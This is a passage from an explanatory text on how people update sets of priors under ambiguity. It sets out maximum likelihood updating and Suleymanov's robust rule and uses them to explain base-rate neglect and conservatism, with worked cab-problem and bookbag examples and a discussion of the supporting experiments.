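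Full Bayesian updating does satisfy a weaker kind of consistency, which Pires uses to derive the rule. After a "Green" report, a juror who goes by the worst case values the ticket at $31. Before the report, this juror is also indifferent between $31 for certain and a deal that gives the ticket if the witness says "Green" and $31 if not. The report therefore doesn't change how the juror compares a bet with a sure amount, though it may change how the juror compares two uncertain bets.

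Other theorists keep dynamic consistency. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes rules by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff under which a plan that was best before the evidence arrived remains best afterwards. But, as Kovach explains, the updated beliefs then depend on the person's options and earlier choices as well as on the evidence. This makes the rules hard to apply to an experiment in which the researcher only asks for a probability.

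Maximum likelihood updating and full Bayesian updating sometimes give the same result. If the announcement about Ellsberg's urn is "not red", every prior gave it the same probability, two thirds, so maximum likelihood updating discards none of them. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies sets like this, where a person has a single prior about everything the evidence can reveal and many about the rest. It proves that averaging the updated sets, weighted by the probability of each piece of evidence, gives back the original set.

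### Keeping the likeliest prior does not produce neglect

After a "Green" report, maximum likelihood updating gives a similar answer to base-rate neglect. The juror says 63 per cent, and a person with a benchmark of 20 per cent, c = 1 and d = 0.5 would say 67. After a "Blue" report, their answers fall on opposite sides of the Bayesian answer of 5.9 per cent. The person with d = 0.5 says 11 per cent, while the juror says 2.7 per cent because they have switched to the lowest plausible share.

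The juror therefore over-updates on both reports, whereas base-rate neglect leads to over-updating on "Green" and under-updating on "Blue". Solving for the two weights gives c = 1.49 and d = 1.10, so an experimenter would conclude that the juror overweights the witness and, if anything, slightly overweights the base rate. Suleymanov classifies this pattern as overconfidence.

The same thing happens with any range of shares around the benchmark. A "Green" report is most probable under the largest share of Green cabs in the range, and a "Blue" report under the smallest, so the selected prior always reinforces the signal. To derive base-rate neglect from maximum likelihood selection, Suleymanov has to let the person be unsure about more than a single share of cabs.

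Rules that respond to surprise come closer to producing base-rate neglect. With the thresholds in the table, both Kovach's rule and Ortoleva's favour higher shares after the unexpected "Green" report but make no such adjustment after the expected "Blue" one. If the juror then reported the posterior for the middle of the remaining shares, Kovach's rule would give 55 per cent after "Green" and 5.9 per cent, the Bayesian answer, after "Blue". This matches only half of base-rate neglect, because the juror does not under-update on "Blue".

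Under maximum likelihood updating, the order of the evidence also matters, and again the effect doesn't match base-rate neglect. Suppose one witness says "Green" and another, equally accurate, says "Blue". The two reports together are equally probable whatever the share of Green cabs, so a juror who hears both at once keeps every share from 10 to 30 per cent. A juror who hears "Green" first keeps only the 30 per cent share, and after hearing "Blue" puts the probability that the cab was Green at 30 per cent. In the reverse order, the juror ends at 10 per cent. Kovach calls this a primacy effect, because an early inference removes priors that later evidence might have supported. Base-rate neglect in repeated updating instead gives the latest signal the most influence, as Ashinoff and colleagues found with beads. Full Bayesian updating doesn't depend on the order of the reports, because it never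 discards a prior.

### Sets that never learn

Keeping every prior has a serious drawback if the set is wide. Suppose the juror knows nothing about the city's cabs and considers every share of Green cabs from 0 to 100 per cent plausible. After a "Green" report, a share of 0 gives a posterior of 0, a share of 100 per cent gives 100 per cent, and the shares in between give every posterior in between, so the range is as wide as before. A hundred more witnesses would not narrow it, because for any posterior there is some prior extreme enough to produce it. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

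*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) summarises three responses to inertia. Peter Walley accepts it as a natural result of starting with no information. Susanna Rinard denies that a completely open set describes a possible state of mind, so on her view the problem should not arise. Aron Vallinder thinks the problem is widespread, at least on some interpretations of the sets. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, argues that sets are the best way to represent complete ignorance, but finds shortcomings in them as a basis for inductive reasoning.

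Maximum likelihood updating has the opposite problem. A "Green" report is most probable if every cab is Green, so a juror who knew nothing about the cabs would become certain that the cab was Green after hearing one witness who is wrong a fifth of the time. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, gives the example of an investor who knows nothing about a new type of drug and sees early test results. An investor who keeps every possible cure rate learns nothing from the results, but one who keeps only the rate that best fits them settles on an exact figure. That figure would be 75 per cent whether three of four patients recovered or 75 of 100.

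A threshold gives more sensible results. With ρ = 0.5, the investor would keep cure rates from 46 to 94 per cent after three recoveries in four, and from 70 to 80 per cent after 75 in 100. Hill proposes a more elaborate version, in which a person has nested sets of priors, one for each level of confidence. After 75 recoveries in 100, the investor might be highly confident that the cure rate is at least 25 per cent, but less confident that it is at least 60 per cent.

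Ellsberg's informal observations also favour a middle course. He asked people about an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, after a sample of one red and one black, or two of each. They still preferred to bet on an urn they knew to be half red, but they were slightly less reluctant to bet on the unknown one. If they had kept only the most likely mix, they would have had no such reluctance, because these samples are most probable from an urn that is exactly half red. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating* gives an example in which an ambiguity-averse decision-maker who follows this rule even comes to prefer the ambiguous urn after balanced draws.

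Another solution is to restrict the set of priors. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) discusses a model in which a person starts with no idea how probable red is on the next draw, but each prior has only as much weight as a fixed number, s, of imaginary earlier draws. After k reds in n real draws, the probability of red on the next draw lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, the range is 0 to 100 per cent before any draws, and 67 to 83 per cent after eight reds in ten draws.

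Inertia differs from extreme conservatism. A conservative person with a constant c above zero moves a little with every signal and eventually becomes almost certain, while someone with a completely open set of priors never narrows it. People with a slightly narrower set do learn, but their c rises with the number of signals. Suppose a person's priors run from 1 to 99 per cent, each signal is 80 per cent accurate, and the person reports the middle of the updated range. They say 52 per cent after one signal and 86 per cent after four that agree, which implies a c of 0.05 and then 0.33. In the bookbag experiments, c falls as the sample grows. The experimenters also usually stated the prior, so participants had little reason to start with such a wide set.

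### Staying close to the old belief

Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, offers a separate model of conservatism that does not need a set of priors. The posterior is a mixture of the prior and the Bayesian answer:

posterior = δ × prior + (1 − δ) × Bayesian answer

A person with δ = 0 is Bayesian, and one with δ = 1 ignores the evidence. If the juror has a single prior of 20 per cent and δ = 0.4, they give a probability of 38 per cent after a "Green" report and 11.5 per cent after a "Blue" one. From these answers, an experimenter would estimate c at 0.56, which indicates substantial conservatism, and d at 0.91, which indicates slight base-rate neglect.

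Kovach derives the formula by weakening dynamic consistency. In his example, a person supports coal power but admits that alternative energy would be better if climate change were happening. Dynamic consistency would require this person to switch to alternative energy after learning that scientists agree it is happening. Kovach allows them to keep supporting coal, because the news conflicts with their original preference. But if someone already preferred alternative energy, and also thought it better if climate change were happening, he does not allow them to switch to coal on hearing the same news.

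The model also violates consequentialism, because the person still gives some probability to outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. If δ = 0.4 and the person initially thinks the three colours in Ellsberg's urn are equally likely, they still give green a probability of 13 per cent after hearing that the ball drawn is not green. That is reasonable if they are unsure whether to trust the announcement, but odd if they believe it.

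Kovach lets δ vary with the evidence. If δ is larger for evidence against what a person already thinks, they discount that evidence more and so also show confirmation bias. He also extends the model to sets of priors by mixing the original set with the set of Bayesian posteriors. News can then make the set larger, so a person who began with a single prior may end up with several and start to avoid ambiguous bets.

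The formula cannot produce an answer beyond the Bayesian one. The usual answer to the original cab problem is far above the Bayesian one, so it would require a negative δ. Kovach points out that a negative δ gives some possibilities a probability below zero. In the urn, for example, the green ball that the announcement had ruled out would get a negative probability.

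## How does updating a set of priors reproduce both biases?

A juror who is unsure only about the share of Green cabs, and keeps the most likely share after each report, over-updates every time. Suleymanov gets different patterns from the same principle by changing what the person is unsure about. Someone who doubts only the signal's accuracy can become conservative, while someone who doubts only the base rate can neglect it, provided the doubt takes a particular form.

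### The rule at work on an urn

Suppose an urn holds 80 balls. Twenty are red, and the other 60 are blue, green or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone's best guess is 30 blue, 20 green and 10 yellow, which gives the benchmark prior. They also think there could be anywhere from 10 to 40 blue balls, 10 to 40 green and up to 20 yellow. Every mix within these limits is a plausible prior. (The numbers come from an abstract example of Suleymanov's.)

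An event is unambiguous if all the plausible priors give it the same probability. "Red" is unambiguous, at 25 per cent, and so is "not red", at 75 per cent, while "blue" is ambiguous. The urn therefore splits into two blocks, the red balls and the balls of the other three colours. The person knows the total for each block but not the mix of colours in the second.

Someone now draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. Under robust maximum likelihood (RML) updating, the person first keeps only the priors that make this announcement most probable, which are the ones with no yellow balls. (Cheng's relative maximum likelihood updating, also abbreviated RML, is a different rule that shrinks the set instead.) Many mixes remain, from 40 blue and 20 green to 20 blue and 40 green.

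The second step chooses the survivor closest to the benchmark. Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p, q) = sum over all outcomes of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the Bayesian posterior from the benchmark prior, and q is the one from the candidate prior. The divergence is zero if the two are identical, and large if q gives a low probability to something that is likely under p. After "not yellow", p is 43 per cent blue, 29 per cent green and 29 per cent red. The divergence is 0.018 for a mix of 30 blue and 30 green, 0.010 for 40 and 20, and 0.003 for 36 and 24, which is the minimum. That mix has the benchmark's ratio of three blue balls to two green.

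Finally, the person applies Bayes' rule to the chosen prior and ends with 45 per cent for blue, 30 for green and 25 for red. A Bayesian with the benchmark prior would have raised the probability of red from 25 to 29 per cent, but this person leaves it at 25.

Suleymanov proves that the three steps always reduce to one formula. Let A be the evidence and let P be the block that contains a given outcome. Write π for the benchmark probability of an event, and π̄ for the highest probability that any plausible prior gives it. Then

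posterior of the outcome = π(outcome)/π(A and P) × π̄(A and P)/sum of π̄(A and each block)

The sum covers every block that the evidence has not completely ruled out. The first fraction divides the probability within a block as the benchmark would. The second sets how much probability the whole block gets, using the plausible prior most favourable to the part of the block that the evidence has not ruled out.

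The rule keeps the probability of unambiguous events as steady as it can. After "not yellow", it keeps red at 25 per cent, because the person thinks the other 60 balls could all be blue or green. After "not green", red can't stay at 25 per cent, because at most 50 balls can be blue or yellow. The probability of red rises to 20/70, or 29 per cent, which is still less than the Bayesian's 33 per cent.

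In a 2021 draft, Suleymanov allowed only total ambiguity, in which every mix inside a block is plausible. Red would then stay at 25 per cent until the announcements had ruled out all three other colours. The model could produce the biases only in their most extreme forms until the later version let people have firmer views about the mix.

The formula gives one posterior for each body of evidence, so the order in which the evidence arrives doesn't matter. This holds only if the person returns to the original set of priors for each update. If they permanently discarded priors, they would show the primacy effect that Kovach described.

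### Doubting the signal

To derive conservatism, suppose a chip is drawn from one of two bags, and a person is sure that each bag was equally likely to be selected. One bag is supposed to be 80 per cent red and the other 80 per cent blue, so the chip is a signal with accuracy α = 0.8. The person is less sure about the contents. They think the mostly red bag could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent red, and the mostly blue bag anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent blue.

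The blocks are now the two bags, each with a fixed probability of one half. If someone draws a red chip, the priors that make it most probable are those with as much red as possible in both bags. That means 90 per cent red in the mostly red bag and 50 per cent red in the other. The probability that the chip came from the mostly red bag is then

0.5 × 0.9/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

The Bayesian answer is 0.80. In effect, the person reasons that red chips must be fairly common in both bags, so drawing one is weaker evidence for the mostly red bag. If the chip had been blue, they would have concluded that blue chips were common in both bags and given the mostly blue bag a probability of 0.64.

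For a general version, let η be the benchmark probability of the hypothesis that the person initially favours, or of either one if they have no favourite. Let β be the signal's accuracy if that hypothesis is true, and γ its accuracy if the other one is. After a signal for the favoured hypothesis,

posterior = η × β_max/(η × β_max + (1 − η) × (1 − γ_min))

This is Bayes' rule with β_max/(1 − γ_min) in place of the stated likelihood ratio, α/(1 − α). In the example, the ratio falls from 4 to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which corresponds to a signal weight of c = 0.42. The prior keeps its full weight, so d is exactly 1. By contrast, Kovach's mixture of the prior and the Bayesian answer also shows up as slight base-rate neglect.

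With total ambiguity, both accuracies could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so both bags could be entirely red. A red chip would then be certain from either bag, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior η. This is the limiting case of conservatism, where a person does not respond to the signal at all, like the non-updaters in many experiments.

The distrustful Bayesian in Noor and Yang's theory averages over the possible accounts of the signal, whereas an RML updater uses only the most likely one.

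The result depends on letting the accuracy differ between the two bags. Suppose the person knows that the bags are mirror images and is unsure only whether both are 80:20, 90:10 or something else. A red chip then has a probability of one half whatever the mix, so the first step rules out no priors. The second step returns the benchmark, and the person gives the Bayesian answer of 80 per cent. Doubting the two accuracies separately is fairly natural for a medical test, which can be good at detecting a disease and poor at clearing the healthy, but less natural for the usual bookbag experiment, in which the experimenter tells participants that the bags are mirror images.

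### Weak signals and strong ones

The stated accuracy α does not appear in the formula for the posterior. If the bounds stay at 50 and 90 per cent, someone who hears that a chip is 60 per cent accurate also answers 64 per cent. They over-update on this signal, although with the same bounds they under-updated on the 80 per cent one. The switch from over-updating to under-updating comes at 64 per cent, which matches the switch point in Augenblick and colleagues' first card experiment. The match means little, since other bounds would have put the switch somewhere else.

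Suleymanov argues that conservatism becomes more likely as accuracy rises, and cites Benjamin's finding that c is lower for more accurate signals. If the lowest plausible accuracy is 50 per cent under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio the person uses cannot exceed 1/0.5, or 2. Any signal with an accuracy above two thirds must then lead to conservatism.

But the bounds can change with the stated accuracy. Someone who hears "80 per cent" may well consider a higher range of accuracies than someone who hears "60 per cent". The last column of the table assumes that people consider accuracies up to ten points either side of the figure they hear.

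| Stated accuracy (and Bayesian answer) | Answer with bounds fixed at 50–90% | Answer with bounds 10 points either side |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 64% | 54% |
| 60% | 64% | 58% |
| 80% | 64% | 75% |

With moving bounds, the over-updating disappears. The person is slightly conservative at every accuracy above 50 per cent, because the same doubt raises the smaller likelihood by a larger proportion. Raising 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by an eighth, while raising 0.2 to 0.3 increases it by half, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 3.

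Over-updating on weak signals therefore requires bounds that extend much further above the stated accuracy than below it. At a stated accuracy of 60 per cent, the fixed bounds extend 30 points above and 10 below. The bounds might stay fixed if people relied on a general idea of how accurate signals are and paid little attention to the stated accuracy. The model takes the set as given, so it doesn't determine whether this happens. Taken literally, fixed bounds also imply that people give the same answer whatever accuracy they are told, so actual behaviour would have to fall somewhere between the two columns.

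### Doubting the base rate

For base-rate neglect, Suleymanov makes the opposite assumption, that the person trusts the signal to be right 80 per cent of the time but doubts the base rate. In the cab problem, the benchmark gives these numbers for every 100 cabs the witness might see.

| | Blue cabs | Green cabs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness is right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Witness is wrong | 17 | 3 | 20 |

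The person trusts the totals on the right, so the two rows are the blocks, but doubts how each row divides between the companies. Let θ be the share of Blue cabs among the correct reports and δ the share of Blue cabs among the mistaken ones. Both are 85 per cent in the benchmark, but suppose the person considers anything from 50 to 90 per cent plausible for each.

A report of "Green" comes from a Green cab in the first row or a Blue cab in the second. The person makes this report as probable as possible by putting as many Green cabs as they can in the first row (40 of the 80) and as many Blue cabs as they can in the second (18 of the 20). The probability that the cab was Green is then 40/58, or 69 per cent, compared with the Bayesian answer of 41 per cent.

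If the witness had said "Blue", the same reasoning would give 72 Blue cabs in the first row and 10 Green cabs in the second. The probability that the cab was Blue would be 72/82, or 88 per cent, compared with 96 per cent under Bayesian updating. The person therefore updates too much when the report contradicts the base rate and too little when it agrees, as base-rate neglect requires.

The algebra mirrors that of conservatism, but here the person uses the stated likelihood ratio and changes the prior odds. After "Blue", the prior odds in favour of a Blue cab become θ_max/(1 − δ_min), and after "Green" they become δ_max/(1 − θ_min). With these bounds, both ratios equal 0.9/0.5, so the person treats stated odds of 5.67 as 1.8. The signal weight c is exactly 1, and the prior weight d is 0.34.

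As with accuracy, the size of the effect depends on where the stated base rate lies within the bounds. If the lowest plausible share is 50 per cent in both rows, the adjusted odds cannot exceed 2, so the person neglects any base rate above two thirds. Suleymanov notes that this fits Benjamin's finding that people are less sensitive to extreme priors. With the bounds fixed at 50 and 90 per cent, however, the person would treat a stated base rate of 60 per cent as 64 per cent, slightly overweighting it.

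With total ambiguity, each row could be all Blue or all Green. After hearing "Green", the person fills the first row with Green cabs and the second with Blue ones, so that the witness was certain to say "Green". Then 80 of the 100 cabs are Green, and the posterior equals α, or 80 per cent, which is the answer people usually give. In the draft, Suleymanov gave this as the explanation of the cab problem.

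### What the usual answer demands

Total ambiguity reproduces what Bar-Hillel had called a "very seductive argument", that because the witness is right 80 per cent of the time, this report must have an 80 per cent chance of being right. The argument ignores which colour the witness named, although 17 of the 29 "Green" reports in the table are mistakes, compared with only 3 of the 71 "Blue" ones. A person with total ambiguity about the rows cannot use this difference, because it depends on how many cabs of each colour there are, and they have no firm view of that.

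The usual answer of 80 per cent requires slightly less than total ambiguity. To reach it, there must be four times as many correct reports involving Green cabs as mistaken reports involving Blue cabs. The set has to include the benchmark, so the person considers it possible that at least 17 of the 20 mistaken reports involve Blue cabs. The person must therefore also consider it possible that at least 68 of the 80 correct reports involve Green cabs, which means the lower bound for Blue among correct reports must be 15 per cent or less.

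A person who hears that 85 per cent of cabs are Blue must therefore take seriously the possibility that 85 per cent of the cabs the witness gets right are Green. Even in this mildest case, the prior they end up using has only 29 Blue cabs in every 100. Some people may doubt that the mix of cabs on the road at night matches the mix in the whole city, but it is hard to see why they would go so far as to consider nearly the reverse of what they were told.

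The phrase "trusts the accuracy" raises a further difficulty. The court found the witness 80 per cent accurate for each colour, but the person in the derivation trusts only the overall figure. In the 50–90 per cent example, the prior they select after the witness says "Green" implies that the witness correctly identifies 40 of 58 Blue cabs (69 per cent) and 40 of 42 Green cabs (95 per cent), which contradicts the court's findings.

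If the person accepts 80 per cent for each colour, the share of Blue cabs has to be the same in both rows. This is the juror's case again, with uncertainty about a single share. With a range of 50 to 90 per cent Blue, the person answers 80 per cent after "Green" and 97 per cent after "Blue". The first answer matches the usual one without any strange beliefs about the witness, but the second is above the Bayesian 96. Bar-Hillel reports that people still went by the witness's accuracy when the witness named the larger company, so a range for a single share explains only one of the two findings.

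The derivation also doesn't extend easily to problems without a witness. To test whether the seductive argument explained people's answers, Bar-Hillel wrote a problem about suicides among young adults, 80 per cent of whom were married. The suicide rate was three times as high among the single as among the married, and participants estimated how many of 100 suicides were by single people. The correct answer is 43, but the median answer was 75, which uses the three-to-one ratio and ignores how few of the young adults were single. Nobody in this problem makes a report that could be right or wrong, so a theory that relies on a trusted proportion of correct reports would need something else for people to trust.

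### Two kinds of doubt, four patterns

Suleymanov classifies biases by whether a person over-updates or under-updates on signals that agree with their initial view and on signals that contradict it. In the table below, "stated ratio" means α/(1 − α) and "stated odds" means η/(1 − η).

| Pattern | Agreeing signal | Contradicting signal | What the person doubts | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | Under-update | Under-update | Accuracy | β_max/(1 − γ_min) and γ_max/(1 − β_min) both lie between 1 and the stated ratio |
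| Confirmation bias | Over-update | Under-update | Accuracy | The first is above the stated ratio and the second below it |
| Base-rate neglect | Under-update | Over-update | Base rate | θ_max/(1 − δ_min) and δ_max/(1 − θ_min) both lie between 1 and the stated odds |
| Overconfidence | Over-update | Over-update | Base rate | The first is above the stated odds and the second below them |

Because of the lower limit of 1, a conservative person never updates in the wrong direction, and a person who neglects the base rate never goes beyond the answer they would give with even prior odds.

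Confirmation bias comes from doubting the signal mainly when it is unwelcome. Suppose someone thinks a policy has a 60 per cent chance of working, and studies of it are supposedly 80 per cent accurate. They are sure that a study would detect a failed policy 80 per cent of the time, but they suspect that researchers may be biased against the policy, so a study might detect a successful one anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent of the time. A favourable study raises their confidence to 87 per cent, slightly above the Bayesian 86. An unfavourable one lowers it to 48 per cent, well above the Bayesian 27.

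If this person also thinks that studies of a successful policy could have an accuracy as low as 0 per cent, an unfavourable study increases their confidence to 65 per cent, because they take it as evidence of bias. Suleymanov shows that such reversals occur only if people think a signal could point the wrong way, meaning that its accuracy could be below one half under at least one hypothesis.

Overconfidence requires more doubt about the base rate among correct signals than among mistaken ones. For example, an investor thinks a good market has a 60 per cent chance, and a jobs report predicts the market with 70 per cent accuracy. The investor is sure that 60 per cent of mistaken reports come in good markets, but thinks the share for correct reports could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. After a good report, they put the chance of a good market at 82 per cent instead of the Bayesian 78.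 After a bad report, they put the chance of a bad market at 70 per cent instead of 61.

Researchers cannot tell from the pattern in someone's answers alone which input that person doubts, because suitable bounds on either input can produce all four patterns. For example, the person with bounds of 50 to 90 per cent on accuracy over-updated on a 60 per cent signal. With unequal priors, that person would over-update on both kinds of signal and would count as overconfident, although they never doubted the base rate. The model's coverage of the four biases is therefore less impressive than it looks, unless researchers can find out independently what people doubt.

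### Recovering the set from the answers

Suleymanov's main theorem provides such a way, at least in principle. It assumes we know a person's benchmark prior and their posterior after every possible piece of evidence, including evidence that no ordinary experiment would supply. The theorem states six conditions on these beliefs.

The first condition is that the person gives no probability to anything the evidence has ruled out, and some probability to everything else.

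The second condition is that the overlap of two unambiguous events is also unambiguous. We have to infer from a person's answers which events are unambiguous. An event counts as unambiguous only if the relative likelihoods they assign to outcomes inside it stay the same whatever wider event they learn has occurred, and the same is true of its complement. It is not enough that they follow Bayes' rule when they learn that the event itself has occurred. Suppose an urn has 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or yellow. The person has no firm view of either mix and starts by thinking all four colours are equally likely. If they hear that a drawn ball is blue or green, they give each of those two colours 50 per cent, as a Bayesian would. But if they hear only that it is not yellow, they think green is twice as likely as blue, so "blue or green" is ambiguous.

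Three further conditions limit how the probability of a block can change. In the urn with 80 balls, the block of blue, green and yellow starts with odds of 3 to 1 against red.

- When evidence rules out part of a block, the block's probability may fall, but by no more than Bayes' rule requires.
- The odds fall faster as the block shrinks. Ruling out green reduces them from 3 to 2.5, but if yellow has already gone, ruling out green reduces them from 3 to 2.
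- Evidence against part of a block and evidence against something outside it have separate effects on the log odds, which simply add up.

The last condition is that beliefs within a block always keep the benchmark's proportions. A person who learns that the ball is blue or green learns nothing about the mix of those two colours, so they still think blue is one and a half times as likely as green. Suleymanov uses this condition to limit violations of dynamic consistency, so that a person may abandon a plan only when they learn something about the set of priors from the evidence.

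The RML rule can generate a person's answers from a "rich" set of priors if and only if the answers meet all six conditions, and only one rich set will generate them. That set can be worked out from the answers. The person in the example gives blue a probability of two thirds when told that the ball is blue or red. They know there are 20 red balls, so they must be acting as if there were 40 blue ones, which is therefore the most they consider possible. If they give yellow a probability of one half when told "yellow or red", the most yellow balls they consider possible is 20. After "not green", their odds of 2.5 to 1 against red imply at most 50 blue and yellow balls together, and so at least 10 green. A few more questions are enough to recover the whole set.

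A set has to meet four requirements to be rich:

- What is plausible in one block does not depend on what is true in another.
- Every part of a block could be more probable than the benchmark suggests.
- For any evidence, one of the priors that make it most probable also keeps the benchmark's proportions among the surviving outcomes in each block.
- For any series of events inside a block, each contained in the next, a single prior makes all of them as probable as they can be.

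Because of the first requirement, the derivation of conservatism uses two separate accuracies, and the derivation of neglect uses two separate shares of Blue cabs. With a single unknown accuracy or a single unknown share, the set would not be rich and the biases would not follow. The requirements also limit what "only one" means, because a small set containing just the benchmark and the priors that the rule selects would generate the same answers without being rich.

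The usual experiments supply too few answers to recover the set. The bookbag task gives only two posteriors, one after a red chip and one after a blue. A person with bounds of 50 to 90 per cent on the accuracy and a person with bounds of 55 to 81 per cent both answer 64 per cent, because 0.90/0.50 and 0.81/0.45 both equal 1.8. To tell them apart, an experimenter could announce only that the draw was not a blue chip from the mostly red bag. The first person would then give the mostly red bag 47 per cent and the second 45. Such a small difference would be hard to detect, because answers are noisy and the question is odd.

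### Doubting everything

The theorem has one exception, which arises when the set of priors is rich and the whole space is the only unambiguous event. There is then only one block, so the second fraction in the formula is 1 and the first is Bayes' rule applied to the benchmark. The person gives the same answers as they would if they had no doubts, so nobody could recover their set of priors from those answers.

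Someone who doubts only the accuracy of the evidence is conservative, and someone who doubts only the base rate neglects it. An awkward consequence of this account is that someone who doubts both so thoroughly that the priors in their set agree on no event's probability shows neither bias. Both biases come from keeping a trusted quantity fixed during updating, and this person has no such quantity.

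Even this result requires the set of priors to be rich. Suppose that in the cab problem a person lets the share of Blue cabs and the witness's accuracy for each colour vary independently between 50 and 90 per cent. This seemingly natural way to doubt all three figures does not produce a rich set, because the prior that makes a "Green" report most probable changes the benchmark's proportions. The theorem therefore does not cover this person, and applying the three steps directly gives a 64 per cent chance that the cab was Green, well above the Bayesian 41.

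Many people give too little weight to both the prior and the evidence. A single rich set of priors can produce both biases at once if the person doubts the witness's accuracy more for one colour of cab than for the other. Suppose they accept that 85 per cent of cabs are Blue and that the witness recognises Blue cabs 80 per cent of the time, but think the witness's accuracy with Green cabs could be anything from 50 to 90 per cent. They put the probability of Green at 44 per cent after a "Green" report, and the probability of Blue at 90 per cent after a "Blue" one. These answers imply a weight of c = 0.71 on the evidence and d = 0.70 on the prior, both below 1.

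But this reproduces both biases only when the person doubts the witness's accuracy with the less common company's cabs. If 85 per cent of the cabs were Green and the person still doubted only the witness's accuracy with Green cabs, c would again be 0.71, but d would be 1.30, the opposite of base-rate neglect. To account for d usually being below 1, the theory would have to explain why people doubt signals more when the rarer possibility is true. Witnesses and tests may well be less reliable for cases that seldom come up, but Suleymanov does not make this argument.

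### Two assumptions that could be relaxed

Suleymanov acknowledges that unambiguous events may not satisfy the second condition. A person could trust that 85 per cent of cabs are Blue and that the witness is right 80 per cent of the time overall, but be unsure whether the witness is more accurate with one colour than the other. "The cab is Blue" and "the witness is right" would then each be unambiguous, but the event that both are true would be ambiguous. The model excludes this uncertainty, although it seems reasonable for anyone told only the witness's overall accuracy.

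The other assumption is that people drop every prior that falls even slightly short of the best. Suleymanov suggests relaxing this with a threshold like Kovach's, so that people keep any prior that gives the evidence at least a fraction κ of the highest probability any prior gives it. The person then picks the remaining prior closest to the benchmark, as before. A lower κ makes the benchmark itself more likely to remain, in which case the person picks it and updates by Bayes' rule.

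In the example with the bags, the probability of a red chip is 0.5 under the benchmark and 0.7 under the most favourable prior. The person answers 64 per cent with κ = 1 and 71 per cent with κ = 0.9. Once κ is below about 0.71, the person keeps the benchmark and gives the Bayesian answer of 80 per cent. In the cab problem with bounds of 50 to 90 per cent, base-rate neglect disappears when κ is 0.5 or less. In this model, therefore, people show the biases only if they doubt the prior or the evidence and are also quick to abandon their best guess for an alternative that fits a single observation better.

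## Does the evidence support the ambiguity explanation?

The experiments that established base-rate neglect and conservatism mostly involved little ambiguity. The cab problem gives the share of Green cabs and the witness's accuracy, and experimenters in bookbag studies usually tell participants the prior and the contents of both bags. Anyone who attributes the two biases to ambiguity therefore has to explain where the ambiguity comes from.

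### Doubting a number you have been given

Suleymanov accepts that most of the evidence comes from tasks like these. He replies that people may struggle to form a precise prior even when they have all the information they need, because the calculation is too complex or the information is hard to interpret. They settle for a best guess and some rough limits. They do not fully trust the guess because they know they have left something out, so they hold a set of priors around it.

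Augenblick and colleagues' noise account also assumes that people allow for their own imprecision, so evidence that they sense it would not favour either account.

In one version of the reply, the prior can be ambiguous even to someone who accepts every stated number. Suppose a person accepts that 85 of 100 cabs are Blue and 15 are Green, and that the witness is right about 80 of the 100, but has not worked out how many Green cabs are among those 80, which could be any number from 0 to 15. Suppose the person then keeps only the prior that makes the witness's report most probable. A report of "Green" is most probable if the witness recognises all 15 Green cabs and mistakes 20 Blue cabs for Green, so the person gives Green a probability of 15/35, or 43 per cent. A report of "Blue" is most probable if the witness mistakes all 15 Green cabs for Blue and recognises 80 Blue cabs, which gives Blue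 a probability of 80/95, or 84 per cent.

These answers imply c = 0.50 and d = 0.57, so this person shows both biases while believing everything they were told. Suleymanov's theorem does not cover this case because it applies only when the overlap of two trusted events is also trusted. The case also does not explain the cab problem itself. People usually answer 80 per cent there, not 43, and the court found the witness equally accurate with both colours, which determines the probability of the overlap.

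An experimenter testing the reply would have to measure the doubt separately from the bias. Before giving any signal, the experimenter could ask participants for the lowest and highest plausible values of each number, including the witness's accuracy with each colour. The theory would then have to predict each person's answer from those limits. Under the theory, a person who is certain that the 85 per cent figure is exact, and that it holds whether or not the witness is right, should not neglect the base rate.

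Enke and Graeber asked people how sure they were of their final answer. That is not enough to test the ambiguity explanation, because someone can trust both the base rate and the evidence and doubt only their arithmetic.

### A base rate seen for a quarter of a second

Chan and colleagues varied how sure people were of the prior instead of asking them to doubt a stated one. In April 2024, 118 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked at grids of 100 squares, in which white squares stood for successful projects and black squares for failed ones. The grid appeared for 0.25 seconds in one condition and for up to 30 seconds in the other, which was long enough to count the squares.

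The computer then picked a square at random, and participants estimated the probability that it was white. Next they learned the result of a test and gave a new probability, and they did this for both possible results. The test was 60 per cent accurate for half of the participants and 80 per cent for the rest.

After each estimate, Chan and colleagues measured confidence by offering a choice. Participants could take $3 if their estimate was within three percentage points of the right answer, or a lottery with a stated chance of paying $3. Someone who prefers the lottery only when its chance of winning exceeds 70 per cent is about 70 per cent confident in the estimate. (This assumes that they do not mind ambiguity. If they dislike it, the method understates their confidence.)

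Viewing time affected people's average answers even after allowing for the prior each person reported. It should not affect a Bayesian's average answer, which depends only on the average prior.

| | Brief view | Long view |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall from the Bayesian update | 8.1 points | 11.9 points |
| Prior weight d | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Signal weight c | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Participants under-updated in both conditions, by 3.8 points more when they saw the grid for longer. They showed both base-rate neglect and conservatism in each condition, but when the longer view made the prior clear, they gave it more weight and the test less. For example, when a grid has 70 white squares and the 80 per cent test is negative, the correct answer is 37 per cent. The estimated weights imply an answer of 54 per cent after a brief view and 60 per cent after a long one.

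Many participants seem to have done this on purpose. At the end, 82 per cent agreed that the more confident they were in their initial belief, the less they should respond to the test.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the brief view always came first. Chan and colleagues chose this order so that participants would not learn which grids to expect, but anything else that changed over the session could also have produced the result. By the second half, people had already answered 11 rounds of similar questions, and some may have stopped paying attention to the test. In the long-view condition, 41 of the 118 participants never changed their estimate. These 41 cannot account for the whole effect, since most participants' individual estimates of c also fell, but fatigue could have affected the others too.

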